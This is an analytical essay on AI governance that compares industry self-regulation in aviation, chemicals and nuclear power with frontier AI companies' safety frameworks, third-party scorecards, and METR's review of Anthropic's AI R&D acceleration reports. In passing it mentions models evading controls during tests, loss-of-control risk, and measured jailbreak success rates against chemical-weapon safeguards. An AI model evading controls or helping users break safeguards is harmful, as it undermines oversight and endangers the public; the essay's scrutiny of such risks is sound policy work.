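Two years later the US government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards in confidence. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots. NASA removes identifying details and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system excludes crimes and accidents, so nobody can use a report to escape responsibility for a crash.

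In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It looks for patterns in accident and incident data, agrees on the most useful fixes, and tracks whether its members make them. The team set out to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent in ten years, and reported a fall of 83 per cent by 2008. Better cockpit equipment and new regulations also contributed, so this figure does not isolate the effect of voluntary cooperation. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, still judge that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power.

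Wildeford cites aviation as an industry whose voluntary practices later became law, but the law came early. In 1926, when passenger airlines had barely begun, Congress passed an act under which pilots needed licences and aircraft needed certificates. Leading figures in aviation had asked for it. Confidential reporting and joint safety teams were added to binding rules half a century or more later.

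### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already losing public support, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all members had to join.

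The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but it let each company set its own targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but through the 1990s it never did.

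*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By 1996, 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities. Using the toxic emissions reports that federal law required, King and Lenox added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They compared this total with the total expected for a facility of the same size in the same part of the industry. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size, and its improvement was the yearly change in that score.

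Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 only non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox thought some companies had used membership to look responsible and relieve the pressure to clean up.

The evidence that membership failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because it draws only on companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, and the programme covered things that emissions do not measure, such as emergency planning. But no version of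 the analysis found that members had cut pollution faster than non-members.

The industry later made the programme stricter. The industry replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. King later summarised effective programmes, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, as having outside pressure, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules.

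### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked, and frontier AI has only some of them. Writers on AI governance still often borrow ideas from these industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of their work, finds them quite optimistic that AI safety regulation can build on proven frameworks.

**Visible accidents.** Three Mile Island was a useful warning because everyone knew which plant had failed, investigators could find out why, and the public suffered little physical harm. Trout observed in December 2025 that frontier AI had not yet had a major accident. When one comes, it may be harder to trace. Investigators might, for example, find a home-made pathogen without learning which model, if any, had helped to design it.

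Aviation's approach suits AI better because it does not depend on disasters. Developers could tell one another when a user gets past a model's safeguards and obtains real help with a weapon, or when a model evades its controls during a test. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information, which Ball cites as a sign that private governance can work. But while a pilot who files a report has some protection from punishment, a developer that describes its own near miss might be giving evidence to a future plaintiff unless the law protects it in a similar way.

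Trout argues that AI companies share a reputation much as nuclear reactor owners do, so one company's carelessness could bring a public backlash and strict regulation on them all. This gives them a reason to police one another, but also a temptation to leave the policing to others. From 1975, American law required every reactor owner to help pay for a major accident at anyone else's plant, but the owners created no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident.

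AI companies' fates are also less closely tied. Electric utilities mostly served separate territories at state-controlled prices, so a careless utility could not take its careful neighbour's customers. AI developers compete directly and might benefit from a rival's scandal. In the earlier payoff table, a Fast firm took 30 in revenue from a Careful one; for two neighbouring utilities, that figure would be close to zero. A shared reputation also gives an American developer no way to discipline a foreign one, or someone who modifies an open-weight model, though either could cause an accident that discredits the industry. And if companies expect the government to rescue an industry it considers vital, they have less to fear from a disaster.

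A shared reputation can lead companies to work on public relations as easily as on safety. King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can protect its members by improving public opinion of them without changing their behavior. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is not allowed to promote nuclear power, and an AI equivalent would probably need a similar ban on promoting AI.

**Comparable measures.** INPO can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses at every plant. King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's failure only because federal law required the whole industry to report its emissions in a common form. They wrote that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

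Frontier AI developers are still hard to compare on safety, since each chooses its own tests and good scores are a poor guide to real-world risk. Counting reactor shutdowns does not directly measure the risk of a meltdown either, but engineers understand how one kind of failure can lead to the other. Nobody has a comparable understanding of which test results would predict an AI disaster. An AI inspectorate could still grade companies on things that are easier to compare, such as how well they protect their model weights or how quickly they respond to reports of misuse.

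**Inspection and penalties.** The small number of leading AI developers helps here, since they have fewer chief executives than INPO's 26. When the presidential commission proposed something like INPO for the oil industry, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* listed the obstacles: many more companies and projects, more varied technology, and executives' fear of losing trade secrets. AI companies would surely share that fear. INPO sends one company's engineers to inspect another's plant, but no AI developer is likely to let a competitor's researchers study its newest model. Independent evaluators could inspect the models instead, and Anthropic and OpenAI took a step in that direction in September 2026 by promising them access.

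Evaluators who find a problem still need a way to make the company fix it. Competition law often limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another, as King and Lenox noted of the chemical industry. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO, and proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they jointly own. The insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more, and the legal mandate could shield their cooperation on safety from competition law. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

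Such an insurer would have to set prices for disasters that have never happened, and Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion. The inspections might be worth having even if the insurance covered only a fraction of the possible damage. But a company that must buy insurance and accept inspection is no longer regulating itself voluntarily.

**A credible regulator.** Frontier AI differs most from nuclear power on this condition, at least in the United States. Companies need a federal licence to run an American reactor, but no American agency licenses frontier models. William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission, called INPO's kind of self-regulation a "great success", but as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. King and Lenox similarly attributed part of INPO's success to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could punish companies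 based on INPO's findings. Without such an agency, a developer that received the AI equivalent of INPO's worst rating could ignore it and carry on.

The regulator also has to form its own view of the danger. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary programme that relied on large investment banks to assess their own risks. Several of them, including Bear Stearns, badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. In 2008 the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". An AI regulator that relied on developers' own risk assessments could fail in the same way, even if it had the legal power to stop a release.

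## What do company safety frameworks actually commit developers to?

A frontier developer sets the rules for its own risk assessments in its safety framework. The twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 use quite different terms, but their logic is much the same. For example, Anthropic's "capability thresholds" correspond to "Critical Capability Levels" at Google DeepMind and to "High" and "Critical" capabilities at OpenAI, according to the comparison *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*.

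### How a framework works

The company begins by naming a risk. Most of the twelve companies cover two to four of these: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. It helps if the company also explains how the harm would happen. For example, xAI lists five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, so readers can see where a safeguard might interrupt the process.

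The next element is a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. A complete one states both and could be "less than a 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage". OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cost the economy at least hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not state what chance of such harm it would accept, so either one in ten or one in a million would be consistent with its definition.

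Nobody can observe the probability of a future attack directly, so the company needs a measurable sign of danger, usually a test result. Risk managers call this a key risk indicator. One of OpenAI's indicators, for AI that speeds up AI research, is unusually exact. It is met when a full generation of model improvement (such as from o1 to o3) takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

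Once the sign appears, the company's safeguards must reach a stated strength. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, each level of capability had a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next set in place before a model reached the next level.

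Someone then has to verify that the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability and that the safeguards work. The timing of tests also matters because models keep improving after release. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

Finally, someone needs the power to stop the project. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

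### One rule, written two ways

Suppose an invented company publishes this rule about biological weapons:

> We accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that our model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills more than 100 people. Before release, and every three months afterwards, an outside laboratory will ask novices to plan the production of a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Half will use the model and half only the internet. If the model at least doubles the share of steps novices get right, we will offer it only while our safeguards stop at least 99 per cent of the laboratory's simulated attackers. The laboratory will publish its results unedited. Our chief risk officer can block a release, and only the board can overrule that block, in a published decision.

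A second company covers the same risk more briefly:

> If a model may give malicious actors meaningful uplift, we will consider appropriate safeguards before deployment, drawing on outside expertise where useful. Senior leadership makes the final decision.

("Uplift" is the field's word for help beyond what people could get elsewhere.)

Suppose both companies have a model with the same abilities. Novices get 30 per cent of the steps right using the internet and 66 per cent using the model, and the safeguards stop 96 per cent of simulated attackers.

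| What an outsider might want to predict | Strong form | Vague form |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company run this test before release? | Yes | Unknown |
| Does the result count as dangerous? | Yes, 66 is more than twice 30 | Depends on "meaningful" |
| Can the company release the model now? | No, unless the board overrules in public | Yes, if leadership finds the safeguards "appropriate" |
| What would make release acceptable? | Stopping three more attackers in every hundred | Unknown |
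| Will the public see the results? | Yes | Unknown |
| What if the safeguards fail a test next year? | The company withdraws the model until they pass | Unknown |

The second company could release the model or withhold it, and either way it would have kept its promise.

The strong form also lets outsiders find errors in the company's reasoning before a release, whereas the vague form is not specific enough to check. Suppose 50 people a year seriously try to use the model for an attack, and anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding because of the model's help. If the safeguards stop 99 per cent of these people, 0.5 a year get through on average, so the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.5 × 1 per cent, or 1 in 200. That is five times the company's stated tolerance, and the safeguards would have to stop 99.8 per cent to meet it.

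A precise rule can still be a bad one. If the first company had set the trigger at a tenfold improvement, no model could ever have set it off, because novices already get 30 per cent right without the model.

### How real frameworks score

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found most of them much closer to the vague form. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification (known and unknown dangers), risk analysis and evaluation (tolerances and thresholds), risk treatment (safeguards and the checks on them), and risk governance (who decides and who oversees the decision). SaferAI scored each criterion from 0 per cent, if the company did not mention the matter, to 100 per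 cent, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may".

Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
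| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| *Median* | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| *Best of all peers combined* | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

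For the last row, SaferAI took the highest score any company had reached on each criterion. A company that copied the best existing wording on each criterion would score 54 per cent, which is three times the median but still well short of the full standard.

No company reached 25 per cent on the risk tolerance part of the assessment. Meta came closest, at 22 per cent, because it names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company paired a severity with a probability, and almost none explained how it had chosen its tolerance or whether it had consulted anyone outside the company. Google DeepMind declined to set a tolerance for misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because its thresholds there were "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

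**Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored zero for commitments to look for dangers not already on their lists, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. This is odd because a technique already exists: in open-ended red-teaming, testers search for anything harmful instead of working through known categories. In its first framework, OpenAI set up a workstream to find new kinds of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The version that SaferAI assessed had no such workstream.

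The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 30 per cent. OpenAI describes what should be true of a safe model, such as that it cannot carry out tasks autonomously, but gives no measurable standard for establishing this. Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches" for models that reach its highest misalignment level. The scores are probably low more because nobody has a proven method than because companies are reluctant to commit. A company could still promise to stop at a certain point if research had not produced a method by then.

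Promises to halt development were heavily qualified and left companies discretion. Four companies shared the top score of 50 per cent for a policy on halting development. OpenAI promised to halt at its Critical thresholds, but its policy did not cover withdrawing models already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's rule applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that matched a rival's dangerous ability might not trigger it.

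Anthropic, the fourth, committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. In that case it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind likewise allowed itself to weigh its models' risks against those of competitors' models. This is reasonable for a single company, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every company adopts such a clause, the least careful can lower the standard for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has responded that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Both points are correct, and they describe the same problem as the earlier payoff table, in which either firm would lose out by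 being the only careful one.

Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent on that criterion. They did much worse at providing for anyone to challenge the decision. Eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic scored well, at 75 per cent, and even its framework did not make clear whether the officer makes the risky decisions or checks them.

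Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees independent of a project check whether the company's controls are working. Microsoft scored highest, with 50. External audits were somewhat more common. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, promised one every year. Anthropic promised roughly the same, but limited the auditors to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that staff had written a safeguards report without checking whether the safeguards worked. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

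### How much the scores can bear

SaferAI scored written frameworks, so a developer could score well with a strong framework it ignored, or badly with a thin one despite having careful staff. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five leading developers. The leaders might have something to learn from those companies, but those companies may also find bold promises easier to make because they are less likely to build a model that tests them.

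The assessment also gives a company credit for having a threshold without evaluating whether the threshold is any good. The hypothetical company with the impossible tenfold trigger would get credit for stating a number.

Small differences in rank mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point only because of its governance score. Averaging the other three dimensions puts OpenAI ahead by about 33 per cent to 29 and moves G42 from third place to fifth. (SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.) Assessments that look beyond frameworks also rank some companies differently. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade companies, also lists Google DeepMind above Meta.

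SaferAI judged companies against practices that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop, and its researchers call this standard aspirational. The standard also suits some companies better than others. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophe, which may partly explain why Cohere came last. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared frameworks with international risk-management standards and praised the frameworks as agile and suited to frontier AI. But it found the same central gap as SaferAI: companies often don't explain why they chose a threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

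Some of the documents have since changed. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the company removed its unilateral pause commitment. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites version 3.4 of that policy, in force since July 2026, and a renamed Meta framework from October. The scores for those two companies therefore reflect the 2025 texts and don't show whether the newer ones are better.

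### Is it too early for numbers?

Developers can reply that SaferAI is asking for numbers nobody knows how to produce. If the science of testing AI is immature, a numerical threshold may be falsely precise, and a company that commits to a bad number could guard against the wrong thing. Meta wrote in its framework that it hoped publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, which implies that this research is unfinished.

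Independent experts largely agree that the science is incomplete. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking capabilities to it and choosing safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), some of them from SaferAI, similarly describe rigorous quantitative methods as absent in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published by SaferAI. They compared two leading proposals, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that derives thresholds from a network of linked probabilities. After a workshop with 22 experts, they still had open questions about how to build and check such models.

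The invented rule has the same weakness, because its figure of 50 would-be attackers was a guess. If there were only 5, safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attackers would bring the yearly risk down to 1 in 2,000, well within the tolerance. The safeguards are also hard to test. To be 95 per cent confident that they stop at least 99 per cent of attackers, the laboratory would need to run about 300 independent simulated attacks with none succeeding. For 99.8 per cent it would need about 1,500, and real attackers might still be cleverer than simulated ones.

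But that reply is only a partial excuse, because a company can choose a risk tolerance without any science of evaluation, just as a town can set a speed limit without knowing exactly how many deaths each extra mile per hour would cause. The company needs the science afterwards, to find out whether a model stays within the tolerance. OpenAI and xAI already put numbers on severity, and one developer seems to have gone further, at least for a while, by putting probabilities on most of its risk scenarios. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave it 75 per cent for this in a July 2025 score sheet of five companies. By December none scored above 10 per cent on SaferAI's similar criterion, so either that company had changed its text or the assessors had become stricter.

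Comparing developers' safeguard commitments with those of their peers favours the developers, since no company scored above 10 per cent for stating in numbers how well its protections against misuse must work. Yet outsiders now publish measurements of how well such protections do work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports that a single attempt to extract help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably. A developer could promise not to release a model that does worse than a stated figure on a test like these.

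The developer would have to choose the figure carefully. If each attempt had a 1.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting through, unless the developer noticed and banned them first. A break rate also does not translate directly into a number of deaths. With a stated figure, however, outsiders would know in advance which results should stop a release, which is most of what the vague wording fails to provide.

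Immature science is least convincing as an explanation for companies' low governance scores. If missing methods were the main problem, companies would do badly on risk analysis, where the methods are missing, and much better on governance, where they could copy banks and airlines. But the median score is 17 per cent on risk analysis and only 20 per cent on governance. Some of these companies are young and may need time to build an audit department, but Microsoft and Amazon are well established and scored 25 and 21 per cent on governance.

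### Whether frameworks reduce risk

Even a framework with a perfect score would reduce risk only if it changed what the company did. Bengio and colleagues treat the frameworks' effect as uncertain in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The best evidence that they matter comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company activated its third level of safeguards for relevant models in May 2025 and found this feasible. Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging rivals to write similar frameworks, and adds that some companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. This account describes an if-then commitment that led to safeguards, but it is the company's account of its own policy and can't show what Anthropic or its rivals would have done without one.

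SaferAI's researchers distinguish between using a framework to help a company learn and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account. Flexible wording is sensible for learning, because staff will find out that some of their thresholds were wrong, but it defeats the purpose of accountability. The researchers judge that the current frameworks suit learning better.

Lawmakers still increasingly use these frameworks to hold developers accountable. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The first hypothetical company would risk a fine if it released its model at 96 per cent without a public decision by the board. The second could release the same model without breaking its own rule, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise the first company to copy the second's wording.

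## Do companies keep their promises, and can outsiders check?

The White House did not set up a system for checking whether companies kept the commitments it announced in 2023, so four university researchers later built one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For example, the promise to protect unreleased weights became three questions about whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and restricts access to the staff who need it.

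A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to count as "advancing privacy".

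Wang and colleagues gave sixteen companies an average score of 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. The top scorers in that area, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two of the three points. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. None got the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology.

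The scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may behave better than its documents show. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not describe its defences because doing so could help a thief. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own. The 17 per cent figure therefore isn't good evidence that most companies leave their weights unprotected. But at least one company met each of the three indicators in public, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

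A company may also behave worse than its score suggests, because the researchers read documents and did not inspect companies' practices. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Companies scored best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

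Even a perfect score would not show that the promise made a difference, because a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each item and what they changed because of the commitment. Without such reports, the study is stronger evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept their promises than that companies broke them.

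### A missed deadline and a late model card

The Seoul signatories made one promise that anyone can check, which was to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. The eight companies without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

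As far as anyone can tell, these companies faced few consequences for missing the deadline. Their lateness matters less than it might seem, because all the leading American developers did publish and some of the eight are not trying to build the most capable models. But a promise that 40 per cent of signatories can ignore for ten months is weak.

A company that keeps a promise late is harder to judge. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. That August, 60 British lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

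Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it publicly. In April, the company had described the March version as experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

The wording of the promises partly supports each side. Google had promised at the White House to publish a report on each significant new model, and in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments, but neither text sets a deadline for a model's report. Still, the public was already using the experimental version, and calling it experimental did not make it safer. If a model card is supposed to help people decide whether to rely on a model, or help outside researchers spot a missing test, three weeks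 is a long time to wait. A yes-or-no checklist would leave all this out and count the promise as kept because the card exists.

The lawmakers could embarrass Google but couldn't get a ruling, because nobody had the job of deciding what the Seoul text required. The dispute ended with each side repeating its own interpretation. The later dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was also about how to interpret a company's commitments, but by then a California law gave the question legal consequences.

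### Grades from a panel of experts

Grading by a panel of experts allows more room for judgement than a checklist does. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gathers evidence on developers and asks a panel to grade them for its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a US scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

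| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
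| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of much more powerful AI, and six of the nine failed. By contrast, the three leading companies did best, or equal best, on information sharing. Reviewers also wrote that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

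The institute chose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and it is not neutral, since it wants much stricter control of AI than most developers do. Companies get credit under one indicator for endorsing the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised, and under another for answering the institute's own survey. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it is careful.

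It's also hard to say how much this affects the grades, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes the averages and keeps individual grades confidential. Anthropic's C+ could mean that seven reviewers roughly agreed, or that some gave it an A and others a D.

Another difficulty is that the five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the five with the highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have given reviewers more good things to read about. These explanations could both be true, and readers cannot tell from the grades how much each contributed.

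The institute publishes the evidence it gave the index's reviewers, so a sceptic can regrade the companies. The index's results are broadly similar to those of Wang and colleagues, who used a very different method on older evidence and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. But both assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so their agreement may partly reflect which companies write the most thorough documents.

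### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Outsiders who want to know more need access to the company's internal workings. METR, the non-profit that counted the frameworks, has had more of this than most, and its work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of how much such access can achieve.

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for its own estimate of how dangerous its models are. In the February 2026 report, it rated the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research as "very low", partly based on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to some non-public material. It found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence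 supported that conclusion, but did not think the report had shown this. Anthropic planned to change the public version in response.

The next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but it also shows that a company can sincerely believe it is keeping a promise and be wrong for most of a year, in which case asking the company won't reveal the failure.

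METR again found a problem in the section on automated research. In the published report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

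Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster AI research progress. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

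Anthropic's public sentence probably stated the company's best guess honestly, but it left out how unsure the company was. A reader who knew that would have thought Anthropic might already have passed the threshold. No outsider could have spotted the omission without seeing the private version. In early November the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

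### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published the August review alongside a larger study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of that data: training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR did not use the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

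METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

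The published study leaves out most of the reasons for METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress has become "about twice" as fast. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". What remains is mainly an index combining models' benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably conclude that progress had barely sped up, or that its pace had nearly tripled. To accept METR's conclusion, the reader has to trust its judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

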